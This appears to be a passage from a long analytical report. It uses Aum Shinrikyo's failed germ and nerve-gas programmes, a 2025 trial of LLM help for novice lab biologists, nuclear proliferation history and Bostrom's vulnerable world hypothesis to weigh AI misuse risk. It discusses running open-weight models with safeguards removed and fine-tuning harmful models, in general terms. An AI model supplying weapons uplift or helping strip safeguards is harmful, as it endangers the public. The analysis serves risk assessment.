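Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist and yoga teacher, founded the group in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. At first he predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only members would survive it, and finally that Aum should bring it about. Bleek suggests in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections triggered the last change. Aum spent millions of dollars on them and won hardly any votes. By then its members had murdered a follower who wanted to leave, a lawyer for members' families, and the lawyer's wife and one-year-old son.

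Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, and estimates of its assets range from $300 million to $1 billion. It was good at recruiting clever young people. A US Senate staff statement of October 1995, available online from the Federation of American Scientists, lists among its members a former researcher at Japan's space agency, a physicist from Osaka University, an organic chemist and a heart specialist.

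Some of the cult's projects were fantasy. Members went to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's papers for a machine that could cause earthquakes, and others were interested in plasma guns. The nuclear project didn't get much further. Aum bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium and had contacts in Russia, but it got no weapons-grade material from either, because governments guard it closely.

### From microbes to nerve gas

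The biological work was more serious. In 1990 Aum tried to produce botulinum toxin, an extremely powerful bacterial poison, and Danzig and colleagues estimate that it made 450 metric tons of liquid. Mice given the liquid stayed healthy, and a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned showed no sign of poisoning. The cult still sprayed the liquid from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace, but nobody fell ill and the police didn't notice.

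Three years later Aum tried anthrax, releasing it from the roof of one of its buildings in a residential neighbourhood and then from a truck. Some birds and pets may have died, but no people did. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. According to Bleek, Asahara concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

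The chemists did better, producing small amounts of several poisons and enough of the nerve agent sarin to attack crowds. In June 1994 the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto to try to kill judges who were hearing a case against it. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* says that Asahara learned on 18 March 1995 that police raids were likely and ordered his followers to prepare sarin. Two days later, during the morning rush hour, they released it in five carriages on three Tokyo subway lines that meet at Kasumigaseki, the station for the government ministries. The police raided the cult on 22 March.

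Accounts of the subway attack give 12, 13 or 14 deaths, and 14 is the best current total. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors*, a ten-year medical study, cites the Tokyo police for 13 deaths and 6,226 reports of injury. It also gives 8 deaths and about 660 injuries for the Matsumoto attack. Recent news reports, such as Jiji Press's *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (2026), give 14 deaths for Tokyo. The additional death is probably that of a woman whom the gas left paralysed. She died in 2020, according to ETtoday's *東京地鐵沙林毒氣事件31週年 副站長遺孀：憤怒至今無法平息* (2026).

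That toll is terrible, but small for an organisation with hundreds of millions of dollars. A month after the subway attack, a truck bomb built by two Americans killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. Aum could have killed more people with less trouble by using ordinary explosives.

### Why the biological work failed

Danzig's main explanation for Aum's failure with biological weapons is that it lacked practical skill. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said when he presented the study, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Researchers call this tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. Danzig thought people with the right training could make chemical weapons by following a recipe. Seiichi Endo, who led Aum's biological work, had trained as a virologist and had little feel for growing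 bacteria. Other microbes contaminated his cultures, and he may never have had a dangerous strain.

Secrecy made the shortage of skill worse. About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the crimes themselves, and senior leaders even drove the trucks. They could not easily ask an outside bacteriologist what they were doing wrong. They also avoided legitimate suppliers of microbes, presumably because the police might have traced a purchase.

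Members of the inner circle were also bad at admitting failure, and exaggerated their projects' progress to please Asahara. This may help explain why the cult sprayed Tokyo with a liquid that hadn't harmed a mouse. Asahara was a poor manager in other ways. He revived the biological programme in 1992, apparently on a whim, and the cult often lost interest in a weapon when the technical problems became difficult.

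Fear of the police also interrupted the work. In 1990 police arrested three leaders for fraud over a land purchase. Aum then expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police did not know existed. Danzig called the police's pursuit of the cult "remarkably lax", but even their occasional attention made Aum shelve its programmes several times.

Aum's failure had so many causes that it's hard to say which mattered most. Bleek thinks that if Aum had overcome one obstacle, another would probably have stopped it. Even with a dangerous strain, it would have had to grow the bacteria, avoid infecting its own members and spread the bacteria effectively, using equipment that included a pump that one member said "spouted like a whale".

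The chemical programme faced fewer of these obstacles. Aum had suitable chemists and could buy what it needed on the open market. Even so, its followers had only two days to prepare for the Tokyo attack, and the rush probably saved lives.

Researchers disagree about how far to generalise from Aum. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, could find no other group that had tried to acquire and use biological agents to kill on a large scale. *Assessing the Threat of WMD Terrorism* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies) argues that a group as rare as Aum can't be a reliable guide to what will come next. The record since 1995 supports this. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that several prominent Americans predicted a mass-casualty attack with such weapons within five or ten years, and none came. Danzig compared the danger from cults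 to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty. He may well be right, but we can't infer from Aum's case how many cults are as dangerous now.

### What AI could have changed

Endo would surely have found a chatbot useful. He was a trained scientist working outside his speciality, and a language model could have explained the neighbouring field to him. He could also have asked it for advice without letting another person into the plot. A company might have noticed if he had used its chatbot, but he could have avoided that by running an open-weight model on the cult's own computers.

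AI would have helped less with the members' fear of reporting failure. Somebody in the cult already knew that the mice had survived, and a better analysis wouldn't have given that person the courage to insist on it. In principle Asahara could have questioned a model himself, but its answers would have depended on the results his disciples chose to enter. AI also wouldn't have made him patient. He was interested in earthquake machines, and might have asked for detailed plans for more of them.

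A chatbot also can't supply microbes, drive a truck or keep the police away. But it might teach practical skills, and that possibility is most relevant to Dario Amodei's fear that AI will give disturbed but unskilled people the abilities of a trained scientist.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to large language models (LLMs) and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

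For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Participants learned the safety rules and how to use language models, but nobody taught them any laboratory technique or gave them a protocol. They had to decide which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

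The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, the "core sequence".

| Outcome | Language models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew human cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main measure, one fewer person succeeded in the group with language models, a difference that is not statistically significant. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

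They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the interval includes both no benefit and a moderate harm. Under the same model, the probability of some benefit was about 86 per cent. This analysis deserves less weight because it was not in the original plan, but other results point the same way. More people in the language-model group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and the group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

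The models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little, mostly by getting them started, and were less useful for finishing the work. They often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners couldn't tell. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with language models became less confident in them, while those without became more convinced that the models would have helped.

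Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource, ahead of any single language model. This makes sense if much of the missing skill is manual, since a video can show someone how to hold a flask. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it, which complicates Danzig's account. Aum had no YouTube in 1990, so the web may already have removed part of the obstacle that defeated Endo, although growing human cells differs from growing bacteria.

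The trial was easier than a real weapons project in that participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not need to hide, and worked on simplified tasks that they did not have to combine into one project. It was harder in that they could not ask anyone for help and had only four hours a day, whereas a group like Aum could work for years and pay for training.

### What developers said about newer models

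Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as an estimate of the worst that leading AI could do. They did most of the work with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. Several generations of stronger models have since replaced these.

The companies' own judgements have become more worrying, though not uniformly. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A company's assessment of its own product is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models.

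The statement and the trial are compatible because they concern different people. Hong and colleagues studied beginners, and they suggest that trained scientists may get more out of a model because they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. Aum was a well-resourced group with a virologist, Endo, who needed to learn about bacteria. The trial gives some reassurance about lone amateurs, at least with the models of 2025, but very little about trained scientists like Endo.

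### Weapons and models compared

Someone who wants to alter an AI model would not face most of the obstacles that stopped Aum. They would have no microbes to keep alive and would make no smell for neighbours to notice. After fine-tuning a model, they could quickly check the result by typing in a question and reading the reply, whereas Endo's team needed animals to test a batch, and ignored the results even then. If a leader could test the model himself, a disciple would find it harder to exaggerate his progress.

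The ease of copying a model matters even more. Each new batch of bacteria can fail as the first did, and a cult that produces a working batch cannot email it to others. A model file can be copied any number of times without changing. One competent person could therefore supply a harmful model to thousands of people who couldn't build one, so the failure rate of groups like Aum is a poor guide to how many people could obtain one.

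Training a large model from scratch is much closer to what Aum attempted. Even by the lowest estimate, its assets would cover the $9 million in chip rental for a 70-billion-parameter model more than 30 times. The largest runs would cost most or all of its fortune. But money was never Aum's main problem. Much of what engineers learn from failed runs is as hard to write down as the practical skill with bacteria that Endo lacked, and a leader who punished bad news would waste a lot of expensive computing time before anyone told him about problems.

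A modern Aum would have little reason to take that route anyway. It could download a capable model whose safeguards someone else had already removed, and use it to plan an attack or break into computers. To make a biological weapon, Endo would still have to grow the bacteria himself in a laboratory.

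## Nuclear technology: how peaceful demand spread the means to build weapons

Aum Shinrikyo looked for uranium in Australia and never came close to a bomb. Several governments got much further, and some of them used reactors, training or designs that other countries had developed for research or electricity. With its 80-year record, nuclear technology is therefore a good test of the claim that demand for a useful technology leads people to build harmful things with it.

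People have worried since the start of the nuclear industry that civilian nuclear power would help countries build weapons. In March 1946, a committee advising the US government wrote that atomic weapons and peaceful atomic energy depended on "the same industry and same technology" (quoted in Miller, 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*). If the committee was right, every country that bought a reactor would also get some of the technology it needed to build weapons.

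### The material that inspectors count

Reactors and bombs both release energy by splitting heavy atoms. Only a few materials, called fissile, can keep the process going, and two of them matter here.

Nuclear weapons can be made from uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power stations and to about 90 per cent for weapons. Plutonium forms inside a reactor as the fuel burns, and a chemical plant then separates it from the used fuel, which is called reprocessing. Both kinds of plant also have civilian uses, since enriched uranium and plutonium can fuel power stations.

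The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, measures these materials in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is the approximate amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more). A large power reactor produces over 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, but it is mixed into used fuel so radioactive that thieves could hardly handle it.

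Enrichment is harder to police than these numbers suggest. Arms-control specialists usually estimate that about 70 per cent of the work of making weapons-grade uranium is done by the time it reaches reactor grade. The proportions of atoms show roughly why. In natural uranium, 7 atoms in every 1,000 are uranium-235. To reach reactor grade, about 3.5 per cent, a plant must remove about 800 of the other atoms, leaving 7 in 200. To get from there to weapons grade, about 90 per cent, it needs to remove only about 192 more. *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), the doctoral dissertation of the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, notes that weapons-grade uranium contains thirty times as much uranium-235 as reactor fuel but is not thirty times as hard to produce.

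So a country that enriches its own reactor fuel can do most of the work towards a bomb without breaking any rule. But it still needs an enrichment plant and uranium, and inspectors can visit the plant and weigh the uranium.

### The Baruch Plan and Atoms for Peace

The first proposal for controlling nuclear technology was also the most ambitious. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, President Truman's representative, told the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards. Countries would get the benefits of atomic energy from the authority instead of building their own plants. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs. No country could veto the punishment of a violator.

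The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their weapons first. It did not want to admit foreign inspectors or give up its veto, and it was secretly building its own bomb. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Each side had understandable reasons to refuse the other's terms. Baruch's plan would have let the Americans keep their nuclear monopoly until they were satisfied with the controls, while the Soviet counter-proposal would have required them to disarm and trust others not to build bombs.

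With no agreement, the United States tried secrecy. A 1946 law forbade sharing nuclear technology even with the British, who had helped develop it, but Britain still tested a bomb in 1952. President Eisenhower reversed the policy in his Atoms for Peace speech to the UN in December 1953. He proposed that countries share the peaceful uses of nuclear energy through a new agency, which became the IAEA in 1957. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 authorized American nuclear cooperation with other countries (McManus and Marshall, *United States Nuclear Export Controls*). The United States then exported research reactors and fuel and trained foreign scientists.

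Eisenhower's officials knew about the danger of proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. But they expected other suppliers to enter the market whatever the United States did, and they thought a supplier could set conditions. Miller quotes a 1957 National Security Council report arguing that American leadership in peaceful nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept inspection. Over the next two decades, some evidence supported that view, but the policy also had one major failure.

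### India's test and the rules that followed

In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water that the reactor needed to run. India promised to use them for peaceful purposes. It built its own reprocessing plant between 1958 and 1964 with equipment from the United States and Europe, and according to *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, American training helped a good deal. The suppliers had little reason to object, because they assumed reprocessing was for civilian use.

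On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from the Canadian reactor. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and argued that it had therefore kept its promise. Canada disagreed and cut off its nuclear help within days.

India's case fits the claim about productive demand better than any other. Foreigners supplied equipment, including a reactor, for peaceful reasons, and India learned to use it and later built a bomb. The reactor made the bomb possible sooner, but India also had a reason to want one, because it had fought a war with China in 1962 and China had tested a bomb in 1964.

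The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was already in force by then, having taken effect in 1970. Some 190 states have joined it. The treaty recognises the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as the five nuclear-weapon states, and they promise to work towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards, which are inspections and accounting that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, they keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

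This right is a serious weakness because the treaty doesn't exclude enrichment or reprocessing. A member can build the most sensitive plants openly, under inspection, and stop just short of making a bomb.

India's test persuaded the main exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree to require IAEA safeguards and a promise of peaceful use for their exports. In 1978 the United States went further and refused to export to countries that did not accept safeguards on all their nuclear sites, including those built by other suppliers. The group adopted the same condition in 1992.

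The United States also set limits through its own export agreements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2025), it must conclude a framework agreement with a country before exporting reactors, their critical parts or their fuel, and Congress reviews each agreement. According to Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, the agreements with the United Arab Emirates in 2009 and later with Taiwan required them to give up making nuclear fuel, which closes the gap in the NPT for countries that accept the condition.

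Commercial interests have worked against restrictions on nuclear exports. The American nuclear industry lobbied for a 2015 agreement with China because it hoped to sell dozens of reactors there, even though officials acknowledged a risk that China would divert the technology to its military. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) concludes that commercial pressure seems to have driven the decision. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, whose nuclear test had prompted the group's creation, from the condition it had adopted in 1992. By then India was a large market and a useful partner against China.

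### The Khan network

The rules covered governments and large companies much better than they covered an individual who knew the suppliers. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power stations. Urenco used centrifuges, which separate the two kinds of uranium by spinning them as a gas. Khan returned to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of the firms that made the parts.

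Pakistan used centrifuge designs from the civilian nuclear industry to build an enrichment plant, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Customers who wanted cheap electricity had in effect paid for the centrifuge's development.

From the late 1980s Khan's network sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya. It used middlemen in several countries and, in Libya's case, a factory in Malaysia. Many of the parts had ordinary industrial uses, so export officials often had no reason to stop them. In October 2003 American, British, German and Italian authorities diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme two months later, and in February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television.

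Some of his customers benefited more than others. North Korea already had plutonium and trained scientists, and in 2010 it showed an American visitor a working centrifuge hall. Iran spent years getting its first machines to run reliably. Libya, which had the most money and the fewest engineers, ordered parts for about 10,000 centrifuges but had enriched no useful amount of uranium when it gave up its program. A design and a shipment of parts were not enough for a country without people who could make them work. But the sales helped the two customers that had such people, and they happened while most nuclear suppliers were following the rules.

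### What the statistics show about civilian help

India and Pakistan are only two cases, and Japan or Canada could be used to argue the opposite. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) looked at all countries together, using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they also faced security threats. He concluded that even help that looks innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying a reactor, makes the spread of weapons more likely.

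His dissertation of the year before gives the size of the effect in an earlier version of the analysis. It uses a standard model for the time until an event:

*h* = *h*<sub>0</sub> × e<sup>*βx* + controls</sup>

Here *h* is the rate at which countries without a weapons programme start one, *h*<sub>0</sub> is a baseline that can change over time, and *x* is the number of agreements a country has accumulated. The controls include wealth, industry, alliances and conflict. Fuhrmann estimated *β* at 0.106, so each additional agreement raises the rate by about 11 per cent (e<sup>0.106</sup> ≈ 1.11). Other causes had much larger effects. Having a lasting rival raised the rate by 868 per cent, and passing a threshold of industrial development by 325 per cent.

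Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, when it started what Fuhrmann counts as a weapons programme. The dissertation gives the resulting increase in its rate of starting a programme as 88 per cent, adding 11 per cent for each of the eight additional agreements. The increases compound in this kind of model, so the figure should be about 133 per cent. If the estimate is right, many agreements can have a large combined effect even though each has a small one.

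There is some reason to doubt the estimate, because it depends heavily on which controls the model includes. Without them, each agreement raised the rate by less than 2 per cent. With the full set, the estimate is significant at the 5 per cent level using one list of weapons programmes, but only at the 10 per cent level using another. The number of agreements is also a crude measure of help. By 2000 Luxembourg, which has never had a nuclear power station, had signed 63, while India had signed 39.

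Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, published in the same journal as his article. Matthew Kroenig had argued in his own research that a much narrower kind of help enables countries to get the bomb. He called it sensitive assistance, meaning help with weapons themselves, large amounts of weapons-grade material, and plants for enrichment or reprocessing. Fuhrmann's view implies that no category of nuclear assistance is safe, whereas Kroenig's implies that exporters can sell ordinary reactors fairly safely as long as they withhold a few dangerous items, which is roughly what the Nuclear Suppliers Group tries to do.

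Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, compared countries with and without nuclear power reactors from 1954 to 2000, leaving the agreements aside. The last column of the table is calculated from his percentages.

| Situation | Country-years | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme | Programmes started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
| None operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
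| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |

Countries with a working reactor were slightly less likely than other countries to start a weapons programme. When Miller also counted countries still building their first reactor, the group was more than twice as likely as the rest to start one. He then ran nine regressions with different definitions and controls. The effect of nuclear power was negative in seven of them and statistically significant in none. In the regression that controlled for industry and wealth and counted reactors under construction, countries with nuclear power had 40 per cent higher odds of starting a weapons programme, while industrial capacity multiplied the odds by seven.

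Nuclear power did little to help countries get weapons either. Among the countries that pursued them, four of the nine with a power programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one. If North Korea counts as having had a power programme, because a foreign consortium briefly began building it a reactor, the figures become five of ten and two of seven, and nuclear power appears to help.

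Fuhrmann and Miller disagree partly because they measure different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. His measure also covers research reactors and training, and India's plutonium came from a research reactor. Miller deliberately left these out, arguing that a weapons programme needs some nuclear knowledge, so showing that the two go together would be close to a tautology. Training and research reactors could bring a country closer to a bomb even if a power station adds little more.

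The data will probably never settle this question. Miller's analysis of how weapons programmes start rests on about 15 cases, and only four of those had reactors working or under construction. One of the four is Iran, where work on a half-built power station had stopped when the weapons programme began. Miller acknowledges that so few cases make it hard to detect a real effect.

Miller's explanation is that a power programme gives a country skills, but also attracts spies and inspectors and makes the country dependent on foreign fuel that suppliers can cut off. When he wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power and only 12 made fuel for the most common type of reactor. In the 1970s Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all tried to import enrichment or reprocessing technology, saying it was for energy, and in every case the United States blocked at least part of the deal or secured tighter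 safeguards.

A government that wants a bomb may therefore do better without power stations. Israel and North Korea secretly built reactors, and Iraq secretly built much of an enrichment programme. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought that any such programme would depend on a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor. Iraq pursued enrichment instead, and by 1991 it was probably only a few years from a crude bomb.

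Miller calls the fear that nuclear power would spread weapons partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because officials who held that fear worked hard to prevent it from coming true. His findings come from a market in which suppliers imposed conditions and intelligence agencies kept watch, so they offer very little reassurance about what the same demand would have led to without either.

### Nine nuclear powers instead of 25

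In March 1963 President Kennedy told a press conference that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had nuclear weapons. Four nations had them then, and nine have them today: the five that the NPT recognises, plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

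Treaties are the most popular explanation. Fuhrmann's dissertation points out that no country has acquired nuclear weapons while it was a member of the NPT, although North Korea prepared to build them as a member, left in 2003 and held its first test in 2006. This record may not show that the treaty works, because governments that don't want the bomb have little reason not to sign. The dissertation found that members were less likely to start weapons programmes when it used one list of programme dates, but found no significant difference when it used the other.

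Alliances may have done more to keep countries from building weapons. Japan and West Germany could have built bombs, but American weapons already protected them. Surprisingly, Fuhrmann's analysis found that having a nuclear-armed ally had no significant effect, but that result is an average, and alliances may still have mattered in the most important cases. The United States could also put heavy pressure on its allies. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned weapons programmes after American threats, though it is difficult to separate the effect of the threats from that of the alliance.

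*A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* emphasises how difficult nuclear weapons are to acquire, because they take many resources and cause resentment abroad. That difficulty surely explains why most poor countries never tried, but not why Pakistan and North Korea succeeded despite being poor, or why Canada and Sweden, which were rich, have no bomb.

The historical record can understate the effect of sanctions, because a government that fears them may never start a programme. Sanctions work best against countries that trade a lot with whoever imposes them, and North Korea had little such trade to lose. CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World* predicts that US sanctions will become less effective as US financial dominance declines and their targets become better able to retaliate.

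The last explanation is that governments have used force against nuclear programmes. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found that governments attack a programme when they think its owner might use the weapons or become more aggressive, and that fear of retaliation or condemnation does not usually stop them. Many of the programmes attacked were officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards, according to the introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The attacks have had mixed results. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret.

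All five explanations concern what stopped governments that might have wanted the bomb, but most never seriously tried to build one. Miller lists 28 countries that had or were building power reactors and did not pursue weapons, and only 17 that pursued them after 1954. Ten of those 17 have not acquired them. Kennedy's figure was a reasonable estimate of how many countries would be *able* to build a bomb. It was wrong as a forecast because far fewer countries thought a bomb was worth the trouble, some of which other governments deliberately created.

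That may change. Miller (2024) thinks the war in Ukraine has made nuclear weapons look more necessary, because Russia was able to attack a neighbour with conventional forces and use nuclear threats to keep others out. He also thinks the outlook is less dire than it seems. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the whole system depended on cooperation between the great powers and that their growing rivalry is weakening that cooperation. Rivalry alone need not prevent cooperation, since the Americans and Soviets wrote the NPT together during the Cold War, but the great powers cooperate much less now.

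### Iran

Nearly every part of this history appears in Iran's programme. Iran had already signed the NPT when it began building a power station at Bushehr in 1975, with German help. It bought centrifuge designs from Khan. In 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran said the plant would make fuel for power stations, and it had a good argument that the NPT entitled it to do so.

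Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its enrichment to 3.67 per cent and accepted closer inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran then raised its enrichment level in stages, reaching 60 per cent in 2021. Enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and no power station needs such fuel. In June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium at 60 per cent, which contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

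That month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Harvard's Belfer Center (2025) says the strikes carried out long-standing threats to use force to keep Iran from crossing the nuclear threshold, and leaves open whether Iran can or wants to rebuild. Once the bombing began, inspectors could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. In September 2025 the UN restored the sanctions it had lifted under the 2015 agreement, and at the end of February 2026 the United States attacked Iran again.

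Both sides of the argument over whether civilian nuclear help spreads weapons can cite Iran, which is not known to have built one. Its energy programme gave it a legal reason to enrich uranium for two decades, as critics of the NPT had warned. But inspectors could also measure the stockpile at the plants Iran declared, which is how the world knew about the 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. After being bombed twice, Iran's government may decide that it should either have stopped earlier or finished a weapon in secret, and other governments that watched may draw the same lesson.

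### Why no terrorist group has built a bomb

No group outside a government is believed to have had a nuclear weapon. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both wanted one. Al-Qaeda tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the early 1990s and was apparently swindled.

The main reason is that fissile material is hard to make. A state needs years to build an enrichment plant, or a reactor with a reprocessing plant, and a terrorist group would also have to hide it from the government of the country it was in. Libya failed to complete an enrichment plant even with a state's money and the Khan network as its supplier. A terrorist group therefore has to steal fissile material, buy it or be given it.

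Theft is the most plausible of the three. Atoms for Peace made it easier, because many of the exported research reactors ran on highly enriched uranium and stood on university campuses with ordinary locks. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its stocks were poorly guarded for several years. Police have caught smugglers with weapons-usable material several times since, but the largest known seizures were of about 3 kilograms, far below a significant quantity. The United States has restricted its exports of highly enriched uranium since 1992. It has also helped convert many research reactors to safer fuel and taken back the old fuel.

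A government could in theory give a terrorist group a nuclear weapon or the material to make one. But it would lose control of its most valuable weapon, which the group might lose or use on the wrong target. Investigators might also trace the material, and the victim would hold the government that supplied it responsible. Even governments that arm terrorists heavily have apparently judged these risks too great.

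A group that got the material would still need skilled people and uninterrupted time, but these requirements are a weaker barrier than the difficulty of getting it, and it would be unwise to rely on them alone.

The record on theft is reassuring so far, though it includes only the thefts that somebody detected. One failure would be enough to supply an attacker, and fissile material stays usable for thousands of years. But the world has a finite amount of weapons-usable material, and governments know where most of it is. They can reduce the danger by guarding a limited number of buildings, even if they don't know who might try to steal it.

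### Bostrom's easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened without that barrier. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, he did not know how hard it would be to make one explode. Bostrom imagines that it had needed no rare material and that anybody could have done it with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

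Szilard would want to keep this secret, but other physicists would soon think of it too. To persuade them not to publish, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret further. If he convinced the American government to ban nuclear physics, dismissed researchers would guess at the reason, some correctly, and scientists abroad would discover it for themselves. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might ban glassmaking and confiscate window panes, batteries and magnets, but metal is too widespread to eliminate. Bostrom's optimistic version has harsh punishments, constant surveillance and abandoned cities. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and people fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can make another.

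He uses the story to introduce his vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that at some level of technology civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world gets much better at stopping crimes before they happen or at governing itself globally. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

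The outcome depends heavily on how easy the bomb is to make. In a second version, five semi-skilled people need a year to make a single bulky bomb. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive that, though organisations such as Aum or al-Qaeda would become far more dangerous. If the same five people could make a disease that kills billions, he would expect civilisation to end within a few years, because one success would be enough. So a technology can be catastrophic if it makes moderate destruction very easy or extreme destruction moderately easy.

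Bostrom's argument requires only that a tiny share of people want such destruction. If one in 10 million of the world's nearly 6 billion adults did, that would be almost 600 people. Bostrom does not measure this share, but anyone who wanted to build a weapon this simple would have the skill to do it. His conclusion seems sound for the glass-and-battery bomb, but much less certain for anything that takes a team, a workshop and a year to build.

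In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson objected to how people were using Bostrom's idea. Many in the technology industry were saying that technologies such as guns, germs and computer hacking were already making it easier for small groups to do great damage, but he had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for any of them. He also warned against basing law on extreme and unlikely cases. Both points are fair, and the second applies to Bostrom's own remedies, since a government that watches everybody to stop the next Szilard can also use that surveillance for repression. Neither point weakens the thought experiment, which is about what physics happened to allow. The Baruch Plan failed, India used a donated reactor to make a bomb, and Khan sold centrifuges for more than a decade. The world survived these failures partly because every bomb still needed kilograms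 of a material that was very hard to make.

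## The internet: how an open network was misused and what checks followed

An attacker on the internet needs only a computer, a connection and some knowledge, nothing as hard to get as enriched uranium. A program that breaks into one machine will usually break into thousands of similar ones. Governments could not make the internet safe by guarding a few buildings, and for its first 20 years hardly anyone thought it needed protection.

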